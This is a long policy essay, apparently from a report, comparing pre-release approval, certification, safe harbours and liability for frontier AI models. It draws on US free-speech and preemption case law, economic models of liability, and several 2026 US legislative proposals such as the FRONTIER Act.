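People use general-purpose models, unlike medicines, to read, write and reason, so an authority that decides which models they may use could influence what they learn and say. China's filing system does this openly by testing whether answers violate "core socialist values". The Cato Institute warns that American officials would be especially tempted to punish companies they dislike if those companies' products can create political content.

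American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a rule or order that blocks speech in advance. They more readily allow penalties for harmful speech afterwards, for example through a libel suit. In the terms used for AI models, American law generally governs speech through liability rather than approval.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) shows what approval must look like if a government requires it. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it. The state convicted him, though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Court reversed the conviction.

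The court allowed advance review of films only with three safeguards. The censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court, and any ban before the court rules must be as brief as possible. The court must then decide quickly. The judges reasoned that a censor, whose job is to censor, may care less about free speech than an independent court does. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, though one film wasn't finally cleared for six months.

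Three years later, in Teitel Film v. Cusack, the U.S. Supreme Court held that 50 to 57 days was too long for officials to take before going to court. Approval of AI models on the FDA's pattern would break all of these rules:

| | Films after *Freedman* | Approval on the FDA's pattern | American model reviews in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove the case | The censor | The company | The company, in practice |
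| Time limit | A short, fixed period | Six to ten months for a drug | No firm limit |
| Role of the courts | A judge must make the final decision quickly | The company can sue after a refusal | No clear way to appeal |

The burden of proof matters most. In the earlier example, experts couldn't tell whether a model's risk was above or below the limit, so ordinary pre-release approval kept it off the market. Under the Freedman rules, the government would have failed to prove its case, so the release would have gone ahead. Anthropic's draft bill, which would require the government to persuade a federal judge, is much closer to the Freedman rules than to FDA approval.

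### Bernstein and computer code

Whether these rules apply to AI models depends partly on whether a model counts as speech. The closest precedent concerns encryption software. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department classified it as a munition, so he needed a licence to export it. Later Commerce Department rules defined export to include posting the program online where foreigners could reach it.

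Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the application to the president, and no court could review the final decision. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals panel held that this licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A computer can't run source code until another program translates it. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, so the panel treated it as expression.

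The judgment has little force today because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it four months after issuing it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the case ended without a final appeals court ruling, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*. Like the earlier rules, the 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 came from the Commerce Department, relied on export controls and treated access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

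### Is releasing a model speech?

In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and Aaron Scher think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights. The weights are billions of numbers that serve as instructions for a machine, and people don't read them to learn what a colleague thinks. Text that a person produces with a model is probably protected, because the model is a tool for expressing the person's ideas. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) presents this analysis as a starting point.

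If a model's outputs are protected speech, requiring a licence to release the model restrains speech even if the weights aren't speech themselves. A law that required a licence for printing presses would face the same objection, although a press isn't speech either. Michel Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that courts should apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to such laws. The government would have to show that its rule serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than necessary.

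The main counterargument is that courts have often let the government regulate what software does. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, for instance, a federal appeals court rejected the claim that a ban on distributing tools for breaking copy protection was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judges might also apply a more lenient standard to a test of whether a model can take over a hospital's network, because the test concerns an action rather than an opinion. Judge Conway's early refusal in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech also helps the government. The law firm Mintz (2025) described it as the first federal ruling of its kind.

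A test for instructions on making a pathogen is harder to classify, because officials have to examine the text itself. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful ways to resolve conflicts, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. But they acknowledge that safety training can have side effects, such as worsening a model's political bias. A test aimed only at weapons might therefore change how a model answers lawful questions.

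I think a court would probably accept a narrow rule about hacking or pathogens and reject one that let officials refuse any model they considered harmful. The reasons behind Freedman apply even if the case itself doesn't, because officials who fear blame for a disaster have the same bias towards refusal as a film censor. Ben Vagle reaches a similar practical conclusion in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026). He considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

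Free-speech law can also hinder certification and liability, so replacing approval with warnings and damages wouldn't avoid constitutional disputes. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, arguing that the law forces the company to speak. A broad victory could endanger many other disclosure laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a victim of the Florida State University shooting has had to argue that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her claim.

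### Who gets access first

A ban on release rarely keeps a model from everyone. The developer's staff and the officials who test it can still use it. Under Executive Order 14409, trusted partners get access next. When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the government approved customers one by one, according to SAN. In *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, the blogger speechmap calls GPT-5.6 the first frontier model released under a government-managed access list.

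Small companies are unlikely to be near the top of such a list. Legion, a legal technology company in San Jose, lost access to Fable 5 in June and sued the government. Rob Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion said it couldn't regain the ground it lost to competitors during the suspension. The company also employs Canadians working from Canada, so an order against foreign nationals would have excluded part of its team even if its American staff had kept access.

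Medicine has the same problem. Christina Sandefur of the Goldwater Institute, who sides with Flanigan, points out that a few lucky American patients get unapproved drugs through a special programme and that rich patients can fly abroad for treatment. She describes two brothers with the same fatal muscle disease. One got into a trial and improved, but the other was too ill to qualify and got worse. Bans can also create black markets, and Anomaly notes that poor people usually suffer most from them. Someone who can't get an approved AI model may download an altered one from a stranger.

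Certification with liability would let a developer sell to anyone, but it wouldn't guarantee equal access. A developer that fears lawsuits may turn away hospitals or schools, or charge them more. Developers also restrict models by choice, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. Publishing a model's weights gives the most equal access, but it also makes the model available to criminals.

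The case for giving defenders early access doesn't cover a bank or law firm that simply gets a better tool than its competitors. An authority could limit early access to defensive work and publish the conditions for joining, so that a small hospital could apply.

### What bystanders can ask for

A user who puts other people at risk without asking them fails to respect their autonomy. But nobody can ask every bystander for permission. Drivers put pedestrians at risk, and nobody could drive if every pedestrian had a veto.

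Anomaly replies to Flanigan's claim that officials who enforce drug approval are responsible for killing patients. He notes that any set of rules, including building codes and traffic laws, leads to some people dying and others living. He suggests a more practical standard, that a fair system might be one that benefits most people most of the time, so that everyone has reason to accept it in advance. This standard could justify either approving or refusing a model, depending on how many people the model would benefit. It also makes unequal access more serious, because a hospital that can't use a model has less reason to accept the risk that a gang will use it.

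The kind of say bystanders need in a release depends on whether the harm would come in separate accidents or all at once. Suppose a release gives each of 330 million Americans a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a separate accident. On average, 330 people would die, and their families could sue. If the release instead had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in the country, each person's risk and the average number of deaths would be the same. But nobody would be left to sue, so people could influence the decision only before the release.

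A public authority can represent bystanders if it answers to voters and lets outsiders comment. The American framework does this badly because the public can't read it. Bystanders have no part in a certifier's contract with the developer, so a lawsuit may be their only way to object. A safe harbour like the one first proposed in California's SB 813 could remove that option, even for people who had never heard of the certificate.

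### Separating harm to users from harm to others

When the risks fall on informed adults, respect for their autonomy favors certificates and honest warnings that they are free to ignore. It also favors holding developers liable for hiding a danger, because users can't consent to a risk they don't know about. It allows checks on who is using the model and how, to protect children and people in crisis. A user's consent is not a reason to permit a release that puts other people at risk.

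This changes the calculation an approval authority should make. In the earlier example, with a possible benefit of $10 billion and a possible loss of $400 billion, the limit on the chance of harm was 2.4 per cent. Suppose $360 billion of that loss would fall on adults who had knowingly accepted the risk. If the authority counts only the $40 billion that would fall on others, the limit rises to 20 per cent. If $360 billion would fall on others instead, the limit rises only to 2.7 per cent.

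The same general-purpose model can create risks both to its users and to other people. The developer of a closed model can treat these risks differently, for example by letting any adult discuss a risky diet but checking who wants help with hacking. A developer that publishes the weights can't do this, so the authority has to judge the whole model by the harm it could do to other people.

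## Designs that combine approval, certification and liability

When a model harms people who never agreed to the risk, either regime can fail them. An approval authority may have set its standard too low, and a court may never hear the victims' case. Governments often guard against this by using both regimes. For example, an airline needs official permission to fly and still has to compensate passengers after a crash. But if the law is badly drafted, one regime can make the other ineffective.

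### Why use both

Steven Shavell (1984) explains the logic of combining regulation with liability in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. Companies differ in how much harm they could cause. Each knows its own risk, but officials know only the general range and have to set one standard for all companies. Liability adjusts to each company's risk, but it is often too weak because some victims never sue and some companies can't pay.

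Suppose half of all developers are low-risk, with a model that could cause $400 million of harm, and the other half are high-risk, with a model that could cause $6 billion. The chance of harm is 8 per cent if a developer takes no care, 2 per cent if it spends $10 million on care and 1 per cent if it spends $30 million. Ideally, low-risk developers would spend $10 million and high-risk developers $30 million. Developers are strictly liable, but victims collect damages only 40 per cent of the time. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

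| Rule | Low-risk developers spend | High-risk developers spend | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of 30, no liability | 30 | 30 | 62 |
| Liability, no standard | 0 | 30 | 61 |
| Standard of 10, with liability | 10 | 30 | 54 |

If officials rely on a standard alone, their best option is to require every developer to spend $30 million on care, which is too much for low-risk developers. Under liability alone, low-risk developers spend nothing, because $10 million of care would reduce their expected damages by only $9.6 million. When officials combine the two, a standard of $10 million is enough. Low-risk developers must spend that amount, and high-risk developers spend another $20 million to reduce the damages they expect to pay.

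Shavell's main result is that the best standard is lower when developers also face liability. This result depends on high-risk developers being able to pay damages. If they had only $1.5 billion each, they would spend only $10 million on care, and officials would have to raise the standard back to $30 million.

Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson (1990) reach a similar conclusion about negligence in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. Developers can't be sure how much care a court will demand. If they are very unsure, they may take too little, because extra care barely changes their chance of winning. Suppose $10 million of care would cut expected harm from $50 million to $20 million, and a jury would find a careless developer negligent 20 per cent of the time and a careful one 10 per cent of the time. Care then reduces the developer's expected damages from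 $10 million to $2 million, and this $8 million saving is less than the care costs.

A compulsory minimum level of care solves this problem. Kolstad and colleagues find that officials should set the minimum below the ideal level, because fear of a negligence verdict still leads developers to take more care than the minimum requires.

For AI models, this suggests requiring precautions that every advanced developer needs, such as protecting the weights from theft, and using liability for dangers that officials can't yet specify. But this combination works only if a developer that meets the requirements can still be held liable.

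### Riegel v. Medtronic

American courts usually treat a safety rule as a minimum, so a company can obey it and still be negligent. But most claims for damages rest on state law, which federal law can override (preemption).

In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during a procedure to open it. His doctor had inflated the balloon beyond the pressure limit on its label. Riegel and his wife sued, alleging among other things that the catheter's design and label were defective. The FDA had given the device full approval, and in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this approval barred their claims.

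The ruling rests on a clause in the 1976 law on medical devices that forbids states to add their own safety requirements. Congress wrote the clause after a wave of lawsuits and new state rules, according to Sreekumar and Horton's *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare*. The Supreme Court held that a duty to pay damages counts as a requirement, even if the duty comes from general law that never mentions medical devices.

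The Court's reasoning resembles the argument about false refusals. A jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, so the jury may condemn a design that does more good than harm. The FDA is supposed to consider both groups.

However, the ruling prevents liability from supplementing a low standard. In the example above, if a $10 million standard also barred lawsuits, high-risk developers would cut their spending from $30 million to $10 million, and the average cost to society would rise from $54 million to $74 million. Officials could respond by raising the standard to $30 million, but the average cost would still be $62 million.

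Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's own requirements if state law already recognises a similar duty. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court also let a patient sue over a device cleared through the lighter 510(k) route, because the FDA had checked only its similarity to an older device. But in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Court barred claims that a company had deceived the FDA to get a device cleared, leaving the agency to punish that deception.

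Sreekumar and Horton point out that AI devices complicate this, because a court has to work out which features the FDA reviewed. This would be much harder for a general-purpose model. An official might test a model's hacking ability but never examine how it talks to a suicidal teenager. If approval of the whole model barred every lawsuit, the teenager's family could not sue over a danger that no official had considered.

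### Wyeth v. Levine

A year after *Riegel*, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result for a drug. In 2000, a clinic in Vermont injected Diana Levine, a musician, with the nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but didn't forbid the clinic's method of injection. A jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, and the Court upheld the judgment by six votes to three.

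The law on drugs has no clause like the one for devices. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that it couldn't obey both the FDA and the jury. But the FDA's rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning before asking for approval, and Wyeth couldn't show that the agency would have rejected a stronger warning. The Court added that the FDA has limited resources to monitor some 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers know more about their own products, especially once they are on sale.

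Generic drug makers must copy the brand-name manufacturer's label and can't add warnings on their own, so in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the US Supreme Court barred lawsuits that faulted them for not adding one. As a result, whether a patient could sue over a missing warning depended on whether the pharmacist had dispensed the branded drug or the generic.

A law on AI could easily create the same problem by accident. If a developer needed approval for every change, including a better filter against misuse, it could tell a court that it hadn't been allowed to make its model safer. An approval law should therefore let developers add protections immediately and report them later, which would remove that defence and make models safer sooner.

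Congress can also state that approval doesn't end liability, but the wording has to be very clear. American car safety law says that meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt anyone from liability. Even so, in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a lawsuit over a car without a driver's airbag, because federal officials had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety systems.

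### Scherer's scheme

Matthew Scherer's 2016 plan would reduce a developer's liability in exchange for certification, but not end it. An official agency would set the standards and examine the systems developers submitted. Developers would have to provide their source code, describe where they had tested the system and report how it had performed. If a certified system caused harm, the victim would have to prove negligence. For uncertified systems, liability would be strict, and the victim could collect full damages from anyone who had made or sold the system.

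Certified developers can still lose a negligence case, so they have a reason to take more care than the certificate requires. Kolstad and colleagues recommend a similar combination, but in this design developers may decline the minimum standard and accept harsher liability instead.

A certificate that shifts the cost of harm from the developer to the victims is worth most for the models that remain most dangerous after every worthwhile precaution. It saves the developer $20 million if that much expected harm remains after those precautions, and $200 million if $200 million remains. The agency would therefore face the heaviest pressure over the most dangerous models.

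Certification offers almost no reward to a developer with few assets. A company worth $5 million whose model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster expects to lose only $100,000 under strict liability. It has no reason to pay $1 million for tests and a certificate, and under Scherer's plan nobody could stop it from releasing the model.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour can protect a developer far more than Scherer's plan would. Supporters want to spare careful developers from juries that judge them in hindsight. Predictable rules also help small companies, because the cost of defending a case can ruin them even if they win. Under a voluntary scheme, legal protection may be the only thing that persuades a developer to give certifiers access.

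The main danger is that a developer stops looking for risks that the standard doesn't cover. Suppose that a month after certification, an engineer finds a fault with a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 billion of harm. Repairing it would cost $5 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm. A developer that expects to pay damages would make the repair, but one with complete protection from liability would protect only its reputation by doing so. AI standards will go out of date quickly, so developers will often know about faults that a standard misses.

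Michigan tried an almost complete safe harbour for medicines. From 1996 until a repeal took effect in 2024, patients there generally couldn't sue the maker of an FDA-approved drug. The law had an exception for companies that had obtained approval by fraud, but federal courts disagreed about whether patients could prove the fraud themselves or had to wait for the FDA to find it.

New Jersey and Ohio protect drug makers only from punitive damages, and only if the company didn't withhold required information from the FDA, so injured patients can still recover their losses. This suits AI better than a safe harbour that also blocks compensation, because it rewards disclosure while still letting victims recover their losses. A legislature could also withdraw the protection from a developer that learned of a serious danger and did nothing. The first version of California's SB 813 offered a complete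 defence, which was later replaced by a rule that courts may take an audit into account.

### The proposals of 2026

Several American proposals would let the government stop a model, but they differ in how easily it could do so.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Burden of proof | Time limit | Lawsuits and state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Officials judge an advanced model unsafe | The government; the company can go to court | The developer may have to prove that it took reasonable steps | None published | Overrides state AI laws |
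| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary | The secretary, at a hearing | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Shields certifiers from most suits; overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion of damage | A federal judge in Washington | The Commerce Department | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Overrides some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
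| Jayapal's charters | Release of a high-risk system | Federal officials | The developer | Charters need renewal every ten years | Allows stricter state laws |

Another bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model. This would give officials time to run their own tests, but it would be a form of approval only if they could also block the model's release.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated the Senate draft. It would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks (a duty of care) and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would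 give the secretary some of the information an approval authority gets, without making every developer wait for permission. If victims could also rely on the duty in court, the draft would combine a minimum standard with liability, much as Shavell recommends.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), although Crowell & Moring date it to June. The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its full text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires a developer to hire a licensed certifier if, over three years, it has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion on AI.

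The certifier judges whether the developer's safety measures are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. This is effectively the decision rule for approval, but certifiers can't stop a release themselves. If they find an imminent catastrophic risk, they must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary can then suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary judgment. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show that the evidence supports the order, but generally can't challenge the order in court during those 45 days. To keep the model suspended for another 90 days, the secretary must make a written finding, and any renewal requires a new one. The secretary could therefore suspend a model for 135 days before needing a second written finding.

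The bill's rules are much better than the ones Anthropic faced in June, when the directive against Fable 5 gave no details of the security concern. An order under the bill would have to describe the danger and list the conditions for ending the suspension. The bill would also forbid officials from using any other law against a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could perhaps get around this by giving a different reason, such as keeping American technology from foreigners.

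The weakest part of the bill is its protection for certifiers. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A hospital, for example, could not recover the cost of its ruined computers from them. Some protection is reasonable, because few firms would certify advanced models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the developer chooses its certifier, as in Gujarat and at PIP, so the certifier already has a reason to be lenient. The main remaining deterrent is that a certifier must lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Capping the damages certifiers owe would keep them in business while weakening the deterrent less.

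Developers get no such immunity, and the bill leaves states free to enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence law. After *Riegel*, Congress would be wise to say explicitly that the bill preserves these lawsuits. The bill stops states from adding duties to disclose catastrophic risks to anyone, and a developer might argue that this covers a duty to warn customers. Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents.

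Anthropic's draft is the hardest for the government to use. Only the Commerce Department could ask the judge to act, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading companies have disclosed caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. A smaller incident could still help the government's case because the test is about future risk, but a judge who had never seen such a disaster might demand a lot of evidence.

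Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan is at the other extreme. An AI company worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress to operate, and a new authority would approve smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Developers of high-risk systems would have to show in isolated government facilities that the systems were safe. Other conditions, such as union seats on company boards, have little to do with testing. Asking Congress to vote on each large company seems unwise, because members could use the vote to punish a company for its politics.

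None of these proposals was law in December 2026. The FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees and would lapse in January unless Congress passed it. Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, perhaps without Obernolte's support, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September. In late November, Cruz still hoped for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Anthropic's text was a private draft, and Jayapal had published a framework but hadn't introduced a bill.

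Whether federal rules should override state law remains one of the main disagreements, and AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers hadn't settled it. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations asked senators for binding federal standards that states could exceed. Developers would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. But if Congress sets a weak standard and also overrides the states, only Congress can correct the mistake. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, so any law will probably require a compromise on overriding state law.

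### Three releases

The designs differ most clearly when we apply them to particular releases. In the table, "release" means the developer can go ahead without waiting for anyone.

| Design | Routine update of a closed model | Open weights with dangerous biological skill | Strong cyber model for vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's scheme | Release; strict liability if the certificate doesn't cover the update | Release, with strict liability | Release; only negligence applies if the certificate covers this use |
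| Senate draft | Release, with a duty of care | Officials could block it | Release, unless officials block it |
| FRONTIER Act | Release; a public report if the change is substantial | The secretary could suspend it, if warned in time | Release; the secretary could impose conditions in an emergency |
| Anthropic's draft | Release | A judge could stop it | Release, unless a judge stops it |
| Jayapal's charters | Approval if the update counts as a new high-risk system | No release without approval | No release without approval |

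Suppose a developer updates a closed coding assistant so that it works faster. Most of the designs allow the update, which seems right, because the developer can restore the old version within hours. Under stricter designs, officials might treat small changes as new systems. A developer that updates its model 26 times a year couldn't give officials 45 days with each version, because only eight consecutive reviews of that length fit into a year.

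If the update harmed a customer and the certificate covered only the earlier version, the customer wouldn't have to prove negligence under Scherer's scheme. Under a rule like the one in *Riegel*, the customer could probably sue over a change that officials had never reviewed but not over a feature they had approved. A developer might then submit trivial changes for review just to gain protection from lawsuits.

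A small laboratory might plan to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen once users had removed its refusals. Scherer's scheme fails in this case because the laboratory couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic, so strict liability would hardly deter it. In theory, Jayapal's charters work best, because the laboratory can't publish until it has shown that the model is safe.

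The FRONTIER Act has a serious gap in this case. It counts publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer then has to report on the model's risks. But the report is due "before or when" the developer releases the model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A laboratory could therefore publish the report and the weights on the same day. Because it would be too small to need a certifier, the secretary might get no warning beforehand. A suspension the next day would bind the laboratory and anyone knowingly working with it, but it wouldn't delete copies that others had already downloaded. The sponsors could largely close the gap by requiring the report 60 days before anyone publishes the weights of an advanced model.

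Anthropic's draft has the same problem with timing. Its rules would also not cover the laboratory if they follow the company's June framework, which, according to Baker Botts, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. The FRONTIER Act would not cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however much information about pathogens it contained.

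The third developer has a closed model that is excellent at finding security holes and wants to offer it to 200 vetted security teams. Under Jayapal's plan, the teams would have to wait for approval, even if criminals were already using a similar model. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let the developer begin at once. That makes sense if the vetting is good, because the defenders get help and the developer can cut off anyone who misuses the model.

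Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could apply to particular people, uses or ways of accessing a model, so the secretary could bar everyone except hospitals' security teams from using it. In June, by contrast, the government's order was so hard to apply to only some users that Anthropic switched its models off for everyone.

The choice of design would also affect whether victims of a leak could recover damages. Suppose a criminal buys a vetted employee's password and uses the model to shut down a hospital. If the developer chose its own users, the hospital could argue that the vetting was careless. If officials had approved each user, as they did for GPT-5.6, the developer would reply that it had only followed the government's list. The hospital probably couldn't recover from the government either, because American law generally protects officials' judgments about safety from negligence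 suits. A law that lets officials choose the users should therefore state that the developer must still pay for harm caused by its own carelessness, such as ignoring signs that someone had stolen a password.
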